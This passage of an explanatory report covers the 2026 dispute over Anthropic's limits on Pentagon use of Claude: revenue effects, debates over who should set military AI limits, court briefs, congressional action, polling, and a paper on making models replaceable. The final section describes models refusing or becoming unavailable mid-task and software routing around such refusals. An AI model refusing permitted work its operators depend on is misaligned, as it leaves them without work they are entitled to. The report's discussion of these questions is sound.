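| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected revenue | Directly, since the partner switched to a rival model |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | The dispute disrupted the talks, but some may have recovered |
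| A paused contract | $15 million | Probably, though the customer may have resumed it |
| A financial technology company's contract | Cut from $10 million to $5 million | Directly, since the customer cited the "situation" with the Pentagon |

The private deals add up to about $300 million, or roughly 2 percent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic had reached in February. The company probably lost less than that in the end. Most of the total came from deals that Anthropic hoped to make, and a bank that postponed a decision in March could have signed in May. The executives were also gathering evidence for a lawsuit, so they had a strong incentive to count every possible loss.

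More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, so only about one in 3,000 did this. But they may have been among the largest, and others may have left without contacting the company.

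Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, warned that the measures, if they stayed in force, could cut revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars" and that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse". His estimate included the possibility that customers would take Hegseth's post literally and drop Claude entirely. The formal designations were much narrower than the post, and Lin suspended all but one of the measures within a month. In her August ruling, she described Rao's figure as a future loss that Anthropic feared if the full restrictions returned.

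Rao also warned that the dispute could make investors nervous and raise the cost of new funding. 1789 Capital, a firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. Its closeness to the president's family gave it political reasons to stay away, so its decision is weak evidence of how other investors felt.

### Anthropic's business after the break

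The dispute's effect on Anthropic's total revenue is hard to isolate because sales were already surging when the year began, before the ban. Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, contributed to that growth.

Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, so further growth after February would not prove that the dispute was harmless or that standing up to the Pentagon was good for business. Anthropic also raised a large round of funding before the break, so the valuation from that round cannot show the dispute's effect on the company's value.

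The lasting damage is to Anthropic's military business. Before the ban, Anthropic expected its public sector business to bring in several billion dollars a year within five years. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again, but the Pentagon has signed agreements with eight other companies and moved its software to their models. Even if Anthropic won in court, the department would have little reason to make another expensive switch.

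Trump's June memorandum could be a further obstacle. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that it might give the administration a "do-over" if the government lost in court, because officials could cite the new policy and try again to cancel Anthropic's contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, doubted that officials had written it for that purpose and thought they were preparing for the next dispute with a supplier. She also thought the policy would matter only once officials had written it into individual contracts.

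## Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Nearly everyone in the dispute agreed that elected officials, not companies, should make military decisions. They disagreed about whether a company that sells to the military must therefore allow every lawful use of its product. They also disagreed about whether the Pentagon could set limits on military AI by itself, since Congress had passed no law restricting autonomous weapons or the use of AI to analyze purchased data.

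### Elected officials should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", Deseret News (2026) reported. The argument behind his accusation has three premises:

1. People who decide how a country uses force should answer to its citizens.
2. The president, the president's appointees and Congress do so, at least indirectly. The head of a company does not.
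3. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use of something the military depends on is making part of that decision.

Pentagon CTO Emil Michael argued to reporters on 19 February that no supplier should have the power to limit how the military uses AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He said that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations, and people comply. He would not let a company add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He wanted guardrails on military AI, but DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that a company paid by the department should tune them to the department's lawful uses.

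The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made the same argument in the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Leigh Ann O'Neill, its chief legal affairs officer, said that control of operations cannot rest with "a private permission structure" (O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). O'Neill's colleague Thayer wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but may not embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto.

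Anthropic's defenders can answer that refusing to help the military do something is different from deciding whether the military may do it. When Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, it did not decide whether US forces could use them. Anthropic likewise controlled only what the Pentagon did with Claude, and the Pentagon could use another model for anything Anthropic forbade.

In February, though, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. While that lasted, a ban on using Claude for a task was nearly a ban on using any advanced language model for it. AFPI's argument was therefore strongest at the start of the dispute and much weaker after the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other companies.

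The second premise is also weaker than it sounds. Hegseth set the "any lawful use" policy, and no act of Congress required it. A deputy secretary of defense approved the directive on autonomous weapons, and intelligence officials decide largely in secret which purchases of Americans' data are lawful. Voters have little influence over these decisions, but they have even less over Anthropic, and Congress can at least question officials, change the law or withhold funding.

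Amodei accepted much of the argument. In an interview that aired in November 2025, he said he was uncomfortable with a few AI executives, including himself, making decisions about the technology's future (Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). The argument shows that a company should not choose targets or approve missions, but not that it must sell its product for every mission.

### A seller may refuse

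Amodei gave the company's case most fully in an interview on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* records two reasons. He said that Anthropic, as a private company, "can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want", and that a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. He also said Anthropic was a good judge of what its models could and could not do reliably.

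Anthropic is free to refuse any use of its product for any reason, but that freedom doesn't give the Pentagon reason to think Anthropic is right. Anthropic's knowledge of the product does, though it supports the weapons restriction much more than the surveillance one.

Michael's best objection was practical. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had spent three months going through scenarios with Anthropic, asking for an exception each time. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said he told the company, "nor can I predict the future." One of his examples was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield based partly in space. Its interceptors might have 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy and fire, and the military can't station a person in orbit to approve the shot.

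Amodei answered that Anthropic had accepted 98 or 99 percent of what the Pentagon wanted and that, as far as he knew, nobody using Claude had run into the two limits. That makes the burden look small, though users who knew about a ban might not have tried what it prohibited. The Pentagon also writes general rules with exceptions for itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons exempts several kinds of defensive system from senior review without listing every attack they might face. It should have been able to draft a similar rule with Anthropic. But the Pentagon can waive its own rule in an emergency, while it would have needed Anthropic's consent to change the contract.

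That seems to have been the sticking point. Amodei told CBS that in the three days before the deadline, the Pentagon sent language that appeared to accept both limits but added phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Under such a clause, the limits would have applied only when officials wanted them to.

Michael also questioned Anthropic's standing to object on privacy grounds. He told Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and "scrape the internet at mass scale", yet Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from analyzing purchased data. The charge of inconsistency has some merit, but while both AI companies and governments can violate people's privacy, a government can also arrest them, search their homes or put them on a watchlist.

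Another objection is that a company with no rivals isn't like "any seller". A pharmacist's refusal to fill a prescription matters more in a town with only one pharmacy. Governments have laws for such cases, such as the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use. If he had used it, a court could have asked whether national defense required the two forbidden uses. He excluded the company instead, so nobody had to answer that question.

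### Boeing, software licenses and Project Maven

Both sides argued by analogy, and the comparisons people used most often each leave something out.

CBS's interviewer pointed out that Boeing builds aircraft for the military but does not tell it how to use them. The comparison fits in one important way, because Anthropic had no more control over a model it had delivered to the department's systems than Boeing has over a delivered jet. The comparison also matches what officials expected from a supplier.

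Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, whereas AI is new and changing quickly. This is a fair point about reliability. Aircraft makers also tell customers how fast and how high a plane can safely fly, and Anthropic's weapons restriction resembles such a limit. But a pilot who exceeds the limit in an emergency breaks a safety rule without breaching a contract with the manufacturer.

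The analogy fails completely for surveillance, because Anthropic's main worry there was that Claude would be effective. It also understates the leverage that ordinary weapons makers have over the military, which has often struggled to repair equipment because the manufacturer owned the technical data. Manufacturers use that leverage to protect their profits, and rarely to restrict what the military does with the equipment.

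**The software license.** Commercial software comes with license conditions, some of which limit its use. Sun Microsystems, for instance, warned in its license for the programming language Java that the software was not designed or intended for running a nuclear facility. Federal purchasing rules have long directed agencies to accept the licenses that software companies offer the public, if they comply with federal law and meet the government's needs.

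This is closer to what Anthropic sold, and it shows that the company was not claiming an unprecedented right. But under the proviso, an agency can refuse a license that does not meet its needs. Anthropic's commercial terms plainly did not suit an army. Breaking Defense quotes a passage that barred tracking people without their consent, even for "battlefield management applications". Also, while most license conditions protect the seller from lawsuits or copying, Anthropic's surveillance clause was meant to protect Americans who were not party to the contract, which makes it look more like public policy.

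The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and Google employees protested against it the next year. In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract, which was due to expire in 2019.

Michael called the clash with Anthropic "a similar moment" and hoped the company would return to military work, as Google later did. He described the 2018 dispute as one about Google's cloud business, but he seems to have confused it with a separate event that October. Google then withdrew from the competition for a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles.

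The precedent supports Anthropic on one point, because when Google, a major supplier, refused a lawful military use on ethical grounds, the Pentagon found other contractors without declaring the company a danger to national security. But Google left, while Anthropic wanted to stay and keep its conditions, a difference that fits AFPI's distinction between declining business and reserving a veto. Google was also easier to replace, because the military had not yet built its daily work around the company's software.

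Google's departure did not stop Project Maven either. Palantir and others continued the work, and it grew into the targeting system through which US forces used Claude in Iran. A company that leaves can avoid contributing to work it objects to, but it gives up any say in what its successors build.

### Refusal should not bring punishment

Many of Anthropic's supporters in court took no position on whether the Pentagon should have accepted its terms. They argued that the government can get everything it legitimately needs by buying from someone else, and that going further punishes Anthropic and teaches other companies to keep quiet or stay away. A group of former federal judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to KVIA, a Texas television station.

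People with very different interests agreed on this:

- **Former officers.** Newsday counted 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy. Tech Policy Press quotes their view that actions without a legal foundation weaken a military "grounded in the rule of law". They also feared that technology companies would stop working with the armed forces.
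- **Former national security officials.** They argued that the Constitution forbids a president to punish a company for its speech or political values, according to the Society for the Rule of Law, a conservative legal group whose leaders joined the brief.
- **Industry.** Four trade associations wrote in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. If an agency can do that, they warned, companies will "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk.
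- **Free speech groups.** The civil liberties group FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute and three others went further in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). They argued that Claude's safeguards are themselves a form of expression, so pressing Anthropic to remove them interferes with its speech.

Microsoft, which has a partnership with Anthropic, wanted the two sides to negotiate. It pointed to OpenAI's agreement as evidence that they could.

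The government's best reply is that canceling its own contract would have left Claude in Palantir's software, so the Pentagon needed some way to tell its contractors not to use the model.

This reply justifies keeping Claude out of work that contractors do for the department, but not Trump's government-wide order or Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) shows that people sympathetic to the Pentagon could make this distinction. It accepts that Congress gave the department substantial power over supply chain risks, but still sides with Anthropic.

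FIRE's broader theory is harder to accept because, if every design choice in a model is protected speech, the Pentagon could seem to violate the First Amendment just by specifying what it wants to buy. The groups can avoid this result by distinguishing a purchase from a penalty, since a customer may ask for a different product and decline to buy if the seller refuses. But that distinction would protect Anthropic even if nobody regarded Claude's safeguards as speech.

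The long list of supporters is not strong evidence that Anthropic was right, because technology companies had an obvious interest in limiting the Pentagon's power over suppliers, and a government with its own lawyers needs less outside help. But the list's breadth shows that someone could favor military AI, distrust Anthropic's politics and still oppose the blacklisting.

### Congress should write the rules

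On the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Castro (2026), of the technology policy think tank ITIF, asked whether the executive branch, companies or Congress should set the guardrails, and called on Congress to step in. More than two dozen former officials, technology policy experts and academics then wrote to lawmakers asking for clear policies on AI and domestic surveillance, among other things, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*.

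They first argue that both other answers rely on contracts, which bind only the companies that sign them, usually remain secret, and can change whenever the parties or their leaders do. The Council on Foreign Relations complained that "some men in a room" were setting the terms for AI in war, with no democratic input and nothing to make the terms last. A law would apply to every supplier and every secretary of defense, and the public could read it.

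In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company had, but thinks the public should not have to rely on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Anthropic's constitution for Claude could not settle the matter, because the company wrote it for its general models and has said that military versions would not necessarily follow it. Even if the constitution had applied, publishing it would not have given the people it affected any authority over its contents.

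Abiri also cites evidence that companies can consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit partner invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the population, to propose principles for an AI model. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on them showed less bias on nine social measures and performed equally well on language and reasoning tests. However, the experiment involved an ordinary chatbot, and asking the public when a drone may fire would be very different.

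Both sides said that Congress should decide. Michael relied on laws that Congress had passed, and Amodei told CBS that in the long run this was "Congress's job". Amodei justified acting in the meantime by saying that Congress moves slowly and Anthropic could see the problem first. The interviewer objected that if AI keeps improving this fast, Congress will never catch up and the company's temporary authority will never end. Amodei replied that there is "only catching up once", because the issues are few.

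That reply is stronger than it may sound, because a law requiring human approval for each lethal attack, or a warrant to profile Americans using purchased data, would not need rewriting for every new model. But Congress might not adopt Anthropic's limits, and might even encourage autonomous weapons. Anthropic could then no longer argue that elected lawmakers had not yet decided the matter, though it could still decline to sell a product it thought unsafe.

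Even a good law from Congress would give no say to many of the people most affected. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) summarizes a brief that four rights groups filed in support of neither side. The groups argued that Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous killing overlooked the danger of semi-autonomous targeting, which gives people too little time to judge whether a strike is lawful. They also accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of committing war crimes together in Iran, though no court has made such a finding. Both sides had agreed that Claude could help find targets, and Iranian civilians had no say in that decision. Abiri mentions treaties as well as legislatures, and only a treaty could give other countries a say.

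### What Congress did in 2026

Congress had settled none of this by early December. Its main opportunity was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy and authorizes spending.

| Subject | What lawmakers did | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A Senate committee voted to make the Pentagon's senior review a legal requirement | Not yet law |
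| AI in targeting | The House version told the Pentagon to write guidelines | Not yet law |
| Nuclear weapons | The Senate committee voted to ban AI from launch decisions | Not yet law |
| Surveillance | The House failed to extend Section 702, which lapsed in June | Existing orders remain in force |
| Supply chain designations | No change to Section 3252 or Section 4713 is publicly known | Both laws appear to stand as before |

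By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers must agree on one text, and negotiators can drop a provision that appears in only one version. That fall, the watchdog group POGO described the bill as "almost done". On 3 December, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still considering tighter controls on chip exports and were waiting for Trump's approval.

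The Senate committee's provisions, which the Arms Control Association described in July, would narrow the uses permitted under every "any lawful use" contract, as a binding treaty would. The Pentagon could no longer drop the senior review by rewriting its own directive. But the provisions would not ban autonomous weapons, so the bill would still allow uses that Anthropic refused to support.

Lawmakers did less about AI surveillance. The lapse of Section 702 did not affect the analysis of purchased data, which is still governed largely by contracts and internal policy.

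*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, so lawmakers were not simply deferring to Hegseth. But they acted slowly, which helped whoever already held power. Without a new law, the department still largely decided what counted as "lawful."

### What the public thinks

If the government's authority here comes from democratic approval, what people want matters. The best recent evidence comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2026, mostly or entirely before the dispute made headlines. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the results for 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

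Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three did not involve killing:

- analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications

The others did, or could lead directly to it:

- identifying potential targets for air strikes
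- suggesting ways to attack during combat
- a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention"

People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the autonomous defense system lowest. Even so, its average rating fell below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The researchers give the middle as 3.5, but it is 4, which is the only value that fits their statement about the UK.) This does not show that most people approved, because a sharply divided public can also produce an average near the middle.

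Jungherr and colleagues found that the belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for willingness to use military force, the next strongest predictor. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with overall support for the six uses, though it clearly predicted opposition to the autonomous system. Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought it was dangerous to leave such a powerful technology to an enemy.

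These results partly support both sides. People draw a line close to Anthropic's between AI that assists a person and AI that kills without one, but they do not reject autonomous weapons as firmly as campaigners often suggest. However, the question described a defensive system, which is easier to accept, and mentioned only enemy units, with no civilians nearby.

The survey cannot settle the argument over authority, because none of its six questions covered who should set the limits or whether a company may refuse. A respondent could, without contradiction, rate the autonomous system as inappropriate and still think that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, should decide whether to build it. The survey also had no questions about domestic surveillance.

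### Could the Pentagon make suppliers replaceable?

Much of the fight over authority came from the Pentagon's dependence on one model. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose to remove that dependence through engineering. They want the state to own the software that surrounds the models and to treat each model as a replaceable part.

Wei and Shu define "decision sovereignty" as control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, when to change versions, what limits apply, what the system records, and who gives final approval. A supplier can weaken that control without meaning any harm by updating a model so that it refuses more requests, withdrawing the model, or leaving the customer unable to find out why an answer was missing.

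Under the proposed design, if an analyst asked for a summary of 200 intelligence reports, government software would record the request and choose a model. If that model refused or was unavailable, the software would send the task to another. The software would then convert the answer into a standard format, check it against the government's own rules and pass it to a person. It would also log which model and version produced the answer, so that investigators could later trace a mistake.

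This would have addressed Michael's fear that Claude might fail during an operation. As a compromise, the Pentagon could also have used Claude for the 98 or 99 percent of tasks that Anthropic allowed and sent the rest to a model with different terms. The Pentagon would then have had less reason to object to Anthropic's limits.

The proposal has practical weaknesses. Wei and Shu did not build or test a system for the paper, and they withhold some of their methods as trade secrets. The Pentagon would have to test every substitute on the same work, because two models can give answers in the same format without being equally good. Software also cannot replace a model that has no equal, as the government found when it wanted Mythos. If every leading company refused the same use, the Pentagon would have no model to switch to.

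If the Pentagon could easily replace a company's AI, the company would also lose most of its influence. People who trust the Pentagon to set its own limits will see that as the goal. Others will point out that the safeguards in a state-owned control layer depend on the care of the officials who write its rules, and that those officials could rewrite the rules in private.

Wei and Shu want the state to have control, but they would not let a model's output trigger an attack without an authorized person's approval. This rule is stricter than the Pentagon's directive and very close to the restriction Anthropic tried to keep.
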